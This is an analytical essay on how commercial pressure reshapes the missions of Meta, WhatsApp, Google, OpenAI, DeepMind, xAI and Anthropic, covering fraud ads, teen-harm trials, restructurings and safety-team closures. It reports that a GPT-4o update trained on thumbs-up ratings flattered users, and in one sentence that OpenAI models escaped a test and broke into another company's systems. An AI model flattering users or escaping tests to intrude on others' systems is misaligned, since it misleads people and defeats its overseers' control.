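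Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including China. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had said. Meta knew by then how to halve the problem, but it chose a new target of keeping China's share of the harm steady. In May 2025 an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind a group of accounts that had produced $28 million of banned advertisements in a month. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for a tenth of that sum, and first checked that colleagues in charge of advertising growth would not object.

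Meta was reluctant to lose one group of paying customers, the fraudulent advertisers, even though users and honest advertisers both wanted less fraud. The outside consultants Meta hired to study the Chinese market reported that Google and TikTok were stricter with similar customers. Selling advertisements therefore gives a company a reason to tolerate this much fraud but doesn't force it to.

### Juries and states against Meta

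The longer teenagers stay on Instagram, the more advertisements Meta can show them. Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued Meta and its competitors, claiming that the companies designed their products to be hard to stop using. The first of these cases reached juries in 2026.

In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August a judge added $567 million, mostly for treatment, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The two sums total about 1.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 profit, and its share price hardly moved. Meta said it would appeal.

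A Los Angeles jury also decided in March that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta has appealed that verdict too, disputing the finding that it set out to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

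The largest case began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profit before safety by designing its products around how often and how long people used them. He pointed out that Meta earns nothing from people who have put the app down. Ortutay and Chan (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states eight days after the trial began, before Zuckerberg had testified.

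Under the proposed settlement, which needed a court's approval, Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years, but the changes to its products may matter more. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 would be limited to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6am, and only a parent could lift either restriction. Meta would stop showing them like counts and stop sending them notifications during school hours. An independent auditor would check compliance and could take concerns to the states. Most of these terms would reduce the time teenagers spend on the site, which Facebook had declined to reduce in its 2020 test.

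Meta also made some of the terms depend on its competitors. If other platforms accept similar rules, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. Meta owes about $5 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt such protections and pay as much themselves. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), the remaining $12.1 billion comes to $1.2 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of Meta's 2025 profit.

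The condition is self-serving, but it is also sensible. A teenager whom Instagram shuts out after an hour can open TikTok, so Meta loses the advertising revenue and the teenager is no better off. This is the harmful-rival problem that Hart and Zingales left open. The New Mexico judge accepted part of the argument when he declined to make Meta alone verify children's ages, because he thought that would be unfair to the company. A rule for the whole industry would remove the excuse, and the settlement tries to create such a rule by contract.

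The cases are useful but limited evidence of drift. Two juries found against Meta after hearing the internal documents and the company's answers to them, and those verdicts carry more weight than a leak. A settlement does not establish what happened, and Meta had reason to avoid a trial in which it said penalties could theoretically reach $1.4 trillion. It has kept settling since. In October it settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles case while lawyers were still choosing the jury, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Meta maintains that it works hard to keep teenagers safe, and it had introduced special accounts for them before the trials. The auditor may eventually be able to say whether those accounts do much good.

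### WhatsApp's founders against advertising

WhatsApp began by refusing to sell advertising. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, had both worked at Yahoo, which depended on advertising revenue. In a 2012 post called *Why we don't sell ads*, Koum wrote that "when advertising is involved you the user are the product", and that engineers at advertising companies spend their days collecting and sorting people's data. WhatsApp made its money from its users instead, charging many of them about a dollar a year.

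Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion. Co-founder Jan Koum promised users that nothing would change and no advertisements would interrupt their conversations. WhatsApp dropped its yearly fee in 2016, which left it dependent on Facebook for money. Co-founder Brian Acton left in 2017 after disagreeing with Facebook about how the service should earn revenue, and gave up shares worth about $850 million by leaving early. Koum left the following year.

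In June 2025 WhatsApp introduced advertisements in its Updates tab, where people post temporary photos and follow public channels. Private messages remain encrypted and free of advertisements, and people who never open the tab will not see any. Meta says it chooses the advertisements using limited information, such as a person's city, language and the channels they follow. WhatsApp has so far kept Koum's promise about conversations, but it no longer follows the argument against advertising in his 2012 post. It carried no advertising for its first eleven years under Facebook, longer than one would expect if greed alone explained its decisions. WhatsApp could afford to wait because Facebook's other advertising paid for it.

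When the founders sold the company, they lost their say in whether it kept its promise not to carry advertising. That decision now belonged to a company that sold advertising. Acton later acknowledged this, telling Forbes in 2018 that he had sold his users' privacy for a larger benefit.

### What the founders' votes protected

Google's founders tried to avoid this by selling shares without giving up control. They used a dual-class structure, in which a company issues two kinds of share with different voting rights. Management's shares carried ten votes each, as Computerworld's *Google aims to transcend IPO* reported in 2004, so the founders could keep running the company even if they came to own a minority of it. Advocates of good corporate governance disliked giving so few people so much power. The founders answered, in a passage quoted in Memex's *Wow! Was there ever a prospectus like Google’s?*,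 that newspaper companies had used the same structure to concentrate on serious news despite bad quarters. They still defended it in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* as insulation from short-term pressure.

The founders' voting control prevents the takeover in Hart and Zingales's model. No bidder can buy control of Google or Meta from thousands of small shareholders, because the founders hold most of the votes. Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta. In 2019, most outside shareholders voted to abolish his extra votes, but the proposal failed.

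Google had much less protection from short-term pressure. In May 2019 Brin and Page could have outvoted every other shareholder, yet Dischler was worrying about whether Google would "miss the street's expectations again", partly because he thought another fall in the share price would hurt the morale of staff trying to live in expensive cities. Google pays its employees partly in shares, so a bad quarter affects them whatever the founders think of it. This is better evidence for the superstakeholder argument than the OpenAI letter, because a manager gave the share price as a reason in his own words, before anyone had asked him to explain himself.

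Zuckerberg's control of Meta makes it harder to blame investors. Shareholders could not stop him from funding Reality Labs, the company's virtual reality division, which lost more than $17 billion in 2024. That exceeds the $16 billion Meta thought it might earn from scams and banned goods that year. He presumably expects virtual reality to make money one day, so giving up the scam revenue would have been a different kind of sacrifice. But if he could lose $17 billion a year on a project he believes in, he could also have let his enforcement team cost the company more than $135 million in six months.

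Extra votes protect whatever the founders want at the time, which can change. They did not prevent Google from dropping its pledge to keep its AI out of weapons. The models that Brin and Page named in their 2004 letter, the owners of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, are not very reassuring either. The family that controlled the Wall Street Journal sold it to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation in 2007, and the Washington Post's owners sold their paper to Jeff Bezos in 2013.

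## How did OpenAI's purpose change as it became a product company?

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit research laboratory to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders and nothing to sell. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the founders' belief that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". Higginbotham reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (2015) that the backers were putting in $1 billion.

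By December 2026 OpenAI was selling subscriptions, advertisements and access to its models, and it had filed to go public. It had changed its legal structure twice, both times to raise money.

### A duty to humanity and a cap on profits

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could lose much of what it had built by keeping this promise. But it would decide for itself which rival qualified, so outsiders would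 struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

A year later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit board's control. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their money. If a $10 million investment earned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

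Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could have a financial interest in the company, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These terms went much further than Google's 2004 warning to shareholders that it might give up short-term gains.

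In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. That plan lasted about a year. According to OpenAI (2024), by 2020 the company could not raise more capital without showing that its technology could generate revenue before reaching AGI. So it built its first product, which gave businesses paid access to its language model GPT-3. ChatGPT followed in 2022.

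OpenAI sought customers because investors wanted proof of demand. The company argues that its products still served the mission. It learned from them how safety problems in the real world differ from those in a laboratory, and by the end of 2024 more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week, most of them for free. Those benefits are real, but OpenAI now had to pay for the product's engineers, servers and next version with money that only investors or customers could supply.

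### Could donations have paid for it?

OpenAI defends these changes mainly by arguing that charity could never have paid for frontier research, and it is right about the scale of the money needed. The nonprofit received $137 million in cash donations, about a seventh of the sum its backers had announced. Amazon, Microsoft and Google added computing credits and discounts worth roughly $100 million. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, some forty times everything it had received. Better fundraising might have doubled or tripled the donations, but it was unlikely to bring in forty times as much.

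The company has sometimes exaggerated this case. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, said that GPT-3 had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of the company's first GPT model, and that GPT-3's development costs ran "into the billions of dollars". OpenAI cannot have spent billions on GPT-3, because by its own figures it had raised little more than $1.2 billion from donors and investors together when it released the model in 2020.

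OpenAI's mission may not have required it to build frontier models at all. Under its Charter, the mission would also be fulfilled if OpenAI's work helped someone else build AGI that benefits everyone. A charity with $240 million could have studied safety or tested other companies' models. OpenAI argues in the Charter that an organisation has to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. This argument has some merit, since evaluators without their own models depend on developers for access.

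But competitors' spending determines the cost of staying at the cutting edge, so the argument would justify raising $10 billion, then $100 billion, and so on without limit. OpenAI also helped raise that cost. In its 2024 post, it partly credits its own progress for the industry's "vibrant competition", then cites the hundreds of billions of dollars other companies are investing as the reason it needs more capital.

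The need for capital is also a weaker reason for removing the profit caps than it was for creating them. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and, as Ebrahim recounts, had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. So one investor had put in more than the whole 2019 estimate while the caps were in force. By late 2024 OpenAI needed far more than that, and it reported that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. It wrote in its letter to the attorney general that many had declined to invest because of the structure.

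Investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. This was an unusually explicit case of resource dependence, but OpenAI's managers signed the contract, so they share responsibility for the pressure they later cited. The investors seem to have been serious about the condition, because SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the conversion.

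### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision and also removed the other two, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board.

The directors had all the legal power they needed. The nonprofit controlled the company, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors and did not owe anyone a profit. Microsoft had no seat on the board. The director Helen Toner reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Staff were appalled, but investors had signed agreements that allowed for much the same outcome.

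But the board could not make anybody stay. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who followed them, and nearly the whole staff threatened to accept. These employees were superstakeholders, and many were waiting to sell some of their shares. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and held a licence to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company in-house if the staff had joined. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

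Altman had his job back within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

The board's dismissal of Altman may not have been about money or safety. WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review it, concluded in March 2024 that trust between the board and Altman had broken down. The firm found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that the directors had acted within their discretion. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. Both accounts could be true, and directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them can do little to protect a mission.

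OpenAI called the claim that employees had acted out of financial interest "outrageous". It also argued that the nonprofit had emerged stronger, with five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. These reforms are sensible, but none gives the board power over the staff or the supply of computing. Any director who considers dismissing a popular chief executive will also remember that the last attempt failed.

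### What became of the safety teams

In July 2023, a few months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much cleverer than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years. Because the promise covered only computing power already secured, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI secured more. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and 1,000 by 2027, the team would be due 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total.

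The team seems not to have received even the promised 20 per cent of computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that it never did and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and said that spreading its work more widely across research would help the company reach its safety goals. Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do.

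Other safety leaders left too. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* lists John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work and left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, who led safety and left in November.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI, left that month, and OpenAI moved his colleagues to other teams. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

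OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 to promote its mission inside and outside the company. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved all seven members to other work and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments and described the change as routine reorganisation. Seven people in a company of thousands could not have held back many products, so the closure probably matters more as a sign of OpenAI's priorities than for its direct effect on products.

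OpenAI disputes a report that it closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* repeated the report and noted that the company was preparing for a share offering that might value it at $1 trillion. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

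Both sides accept that separate senior people now look after biological, cyber and other risks. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The remaining question is whether specialists with a common boss are still a team. This matters because a group that sees every risk of a model together is better placed to object to its release than several people who each see one.

OpenAI has explained each closure in much the same way, by saying that the work continues elsewhere in the company. This could be true every time, and safety work in a product team may get done faster and change more products. Outsiders could check by comparing the staff and computing devoted to safety before and after each change, but OpenAI does not regularly publish those figures. They can see, however, that by 2026 the company had disbanded several groups with the standing to object, and that it appears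 to have broken a specific promise of resources at least once.

There is also good evidence against the view that OpenAI's mission has eroded. Like other AI developers, OpenAI has published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had judged an unreleased model called Astra to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. The framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, and it did so for the first time. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August 2026, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) were still on hold. It also expected its new security controls to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20 per cent.

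A company that cared only about revenue would probably have described the risk as milder. Still, OpenAI kept working on products for customers throughout the pause. It had also just been publicly embarrassed when its models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, so ignoring its own rules then would have been awkward. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident.

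### Thumbs up

People who use ChatGPT without paying can still influence its models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and many users found that the new version flattered them. It praised poor ideas, agreed with people's fears and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more answers like the ones that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People tend to like agreement, so the new score rewarded it. The new score also weakened the influence of an older one that had limited flattery.

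OpenAI later said that some of its expert testers had thought the updated model felt slightly off. But its automated evaluations, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and the users who tried the model in an experiment seemed to like it. The company released the update, began withdrawing it three days later, and admitted that it had made "the wrong call".

Facebook had the same problem with comments and reshares, but over a much longer period. OpenAI had to weigh its testers' vague doubt against numerical ratings. Nobody needed to mention money, although a company that sells subscriptions has an obvious reason to care whether people enjoy the product. To its credit, OpenAI reversed the decision within days and explained its mistake in detail, which Facebook didn't do in 2018.

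Later that year, OpenAI faced something closer to a choice between paying users and its purpose. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. Some users missed the older model's warmth and complained loudly, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. That may have been a reasonable response to adults who knew what they wanted, but it is uncomfortable given the lawsuits Ebrahim mentions, in which plaintiffs accuse the company of psychological manipulation and wrongful death. Courts have yet to decide most of those claims.

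### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Altman told an audience in 2024 that advertising would be a "last resort" for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company announced that it would try advertisements, and in February it began showing them to some American users of ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription.

OpenAI set advertising rules that resemble Google's early ones. It labels advertisements, keeps them separate from answers and promises that they will not affect what ChatGPT says. Advertisers do not see conversations. OpenAI does not show advertisements to people it believes are under 18, or in conversations about sensitive subjects such as health or politics. It also said it would not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. Judging by Meta's history, that promise is likely to be the hardest to keep.

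There is a decent argument for advertising. Most users pay nothing, each answer costs money to produce, and it is hard to benefit all of humanity with a product that only paying subscribers can use. If advertising keeps a good model free for hundreds of millions of people, OpenAI can fairly call it a new way to pursue its original mission.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, did not object to advertising itself. She worried that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they believed it had no ulterior motive, and that the company would eventually have strong reasons to break its own rules. Google's search engineers resisted the advertising team for almost two decades, so if OpenAI followed its rules for a few months, that would be little evidence of whether it would keep following them.

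Because some OpenAI customers pay for a version without advertisements and others use one with them, outsiders can at least test whether advertising affects the answers. They could ask both versions the same thousand questions about mortgages or running shoes and count how often each recommends a company that advertises. The two versions may use different models, which would make the comparison less reliable, but repeating the test every few months could show whether the gap grows.

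### The bargain of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would keep a large stake and spend its money on charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science, but it would lose control of the company.

Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that includes former OpenAI employees, campaigned against the plan. In *An Open Letter*, the coalition argued that OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, not to build it, and that control over the technology mattered more to that mission than money for good causes. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

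The company completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also got a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

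The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, and it would keep those rights even if its stake shrank. Some accounts confuse this control with ownership. Ebrahim wrote that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, and Gioino (2026) made a similar claim in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

The nonprofit gave up its claim on the largest profits. If an investor put in $1 billion with returns capped at ten times that amount, and the stake earned $50 billion, the nonprofit would have collected $40 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps all $50 billion. In 2019 OpenAI expected that success would bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff, so nearly all of it would have gone to the nonprofit. If OpenAI only becomes a very valuable company, the Foundation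 may do better under the new terms, because it owns a quarter of the business and doesn't have to wait for investors to reach their caps. The caps mattered only if profits were extremely large, but OpenAI was founded with that possibility in mind.

The attorneys general attached conditions before they agreed not to object. The main ones Ebrahim describes include letting a safety and security committee of the Foundation's board halt a new product's release, and requiring the Group's directors to consider only the mission, not financial effects, on safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain's *November update* counts 20 requirements in all. It credits the attorneys general with keeping a mostly independent board and the Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. But the coalition believes the nonprofit no longer has the right to govern AGI after it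 is built.

Nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the Group's board, so it is hard to see who would oversee the Group. At first the only exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap does mean that the people who run the business hear about the mission. But if the two conflicted, the Foundation's directors would have to overrule a decision that most of them had just made as the Group's directors.

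### The missing words

A few weeks after the restructuring, a tax filing became public in which OpenAI's mission statement no longer included the word "safely". The filing gave the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The omission looks less dramatic in light of the history of these filings than it did in the headlines.

Gioino lists the wording in every filing since 2016. The word "safely" appears only in those for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier ones mention building safe AI in some form. The replacement wording comes from the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI says it rephrased its mission in 2019 to serve the same goal. So OpenAI may just have updated the filing to match a phrase it had used for years.

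In 2018 OpenAI also removed from its mission statement a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. In 2021, a year after its first product, it stopped saying that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and adopted the goal of developing and deploying that technology itself. The filing for 2024 also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had survived every earlier revision. Willison (2026) joked in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the company could now get on with generating those returns. OpenAI had by then been seeking them for five years, so the new wording was more accurate.

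The Charter's promises have faded in a similar way. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company, which include neither the fiduciary duty to humanity nor the promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI. Altman did write that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve safety problems before going further. He also promised to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, but he did not say whether the new ones replace the Charter. They do not replace it if Not For Private Gain is right about the attorneys general's conditions.

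### The first year under the new structure

The agreement with the attorneys general required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who did not sit on the Group's board. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. This went beyond the requirement, which any independent person would have met.

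His appointment did little to reduce the overlap between the two boards. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both, including two finance executives who joined in July. The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent. They also list directors' outside interests. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, runs a company that is one of OpenAI's business partners. These interests do not show that anyone made a bad decision, but a board that shares most of its members with the company is poorly placed to reassure people about them.

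The review is advocacy and contains some mistakes. It says OpenAI closed four safety teams after the restructuring, but Superalignment and AGI Readiness had already closed in 2024. It also treats the end of the Preparedness team as settled and dates it just before the July break-in, while the Financial Times put it some weeks later. The count of directors is easier to trust because it matches OpenAI's own lists and appointments.

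The Foundation's assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to $167 billion at the end of the year, more than those of Harvard University or the Gates Foundation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to additional shares.

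The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025 per cent of that sum. The restructuring closed only two months before the end of the year, so this isn't a fair measure of its generosity. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. At the recent pace, approving that much in grants would take nearly 17 years, though a new foundation can be expected to speed up.

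Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is a claim on OpenAI, which is more worrying than how slowly the Foundation spends it. The Foundation is supposed to protect the mission by restraining investors, but it now has much the same financial interest as they do. If the safety committee halted an important release and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its shares alone, over 300 times what it gave away in 2025. Although its directors have no personal claim on that money, they would be giving up medical research and other good works to prevent a harm that might never happen. Under the caps, the nonprofit also stood to gain from OpenAI's success, but it had no $167 billion fortune whose value it could track from month to month.

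Pressure to raise revenue will probably test this arrangement soon. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged over two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below internal projections.

Elon Musk's lawsuit, the best-known attempt to hold OpenAI to its founding promise, failed in May 2026. Musk, who left the board in 2018 and now runs a competing AI company, had accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission and sought $150 billion. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that nine jurors in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours before finding that he had sued too late. The judge then dismissed the case. OpenAI had argued that it needed investors' money and that Musk himself had supported commercial structures while he was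 there. Because of the finding that he sued too late, the jury did not have to decide whether either argument was right or whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

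## Have Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI kept their commitments?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Musk's own AI company, xAI, also began with promises to the public. An ordinary corporation owns Google DeepMind, and xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of its directors. If legal structure protects a mission, Anthropic should have kept more of its promises than the other two when keeping them cost money.

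### What DeepMind asked for when Google bought it

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still runs it, said afterwards that Google had agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work and to set up an ethics board. Google never said who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether the board objected to anything.

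DeepMind's founders also wanted legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind could hardly insist, since it had lost £477 million in 2019 and got nearly all its income from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Google also had a fair case for refusing, since it had kept the laboratory running for seven years and few owners would give up control after that.

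Google did more about military work, at least for a while. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used its software to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. It also admitted that it lacked some of the required certifications, so it may have given up a contract it would have lost anyway. Still, an ordinary corporation turned away revenue because its staff objected, so employees who are hard to replace can evidently push a company to keep its promises as well as to break them.

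In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it would not pursue. It now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by arguing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Many people would reasonably rather see good AI in a democracy's army than in a dictatorship's, but Hassabis himself had asked for the original promise, and nobody said in 2014 that it would expire if competition increased. Time reported that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts, but this time Google kept them.

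Now that Google has deleted the pledge, it can take on weapons work without breaking its word, though the deletion does not show that it has built a weapon.

### xAI's short life as a benefit corporation

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up the status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit before its mission, and xAI was about to complete a $6 billion funding round. Investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but there is no public evidence that they asked for the change, and Anthropic has raised far more as a PBC.

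xAI did not announce the change, and its reputation as a benefit corporation outlasted the legal duty. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion piece that calls the PBC status of AI companies "ethics-washing", gives xAI as an example of a PBC, although it cites a book that came out a year after xAI dropped the status. The piece also quotes xAI's stated mission, to "understand the universe". It is hard to think of a decision that would clearly break that promise.

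xAI did make one promise that outsiders could check. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other developers in agreeing to publish a safety framework by the following February. It produced a draft on time and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The revision took about six, and in the meantime xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model up to then.

In January 2026, people on X, xAI's social network, were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. xAI initially limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, a small but clear case of a company trying to put its paying customers first. The British government complained that the limit simply turned an unlawful service into a premium one, and within days xAI announced restrictions that covered subscribers too.

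SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. By then xAI had no benefit-corporation duty left for the new owner to inherit.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic was set up as a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought this legal structure was too weak. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the structure allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public or give them an incentive to serve it. The trust is supposed to supply that incentive by letting trustees who own no shares vote out directors who neglect the mission.

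Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which means it serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. It holds a single share of Class T stock, which pays no dividends but elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Five trustees decide how to vote the share. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. According to Anthropic, they also advise the board and the company's leaders.

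Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes them as largely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. One of them, Paul Christiano, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz says this looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The criticism is fair because, although people like these are probably harder to bully than most, they will have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to tell them when a model is dangerous.

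The trust was also slow to use its main power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* projected that it would control the board by 2025 at the latest. Its appointees first made up a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board, and they lost it in May when Jay Kreps resigned. His resignation left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The seat was still vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so for about five months he could have won a vote against every director the trust had appointed if the other two backed him. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

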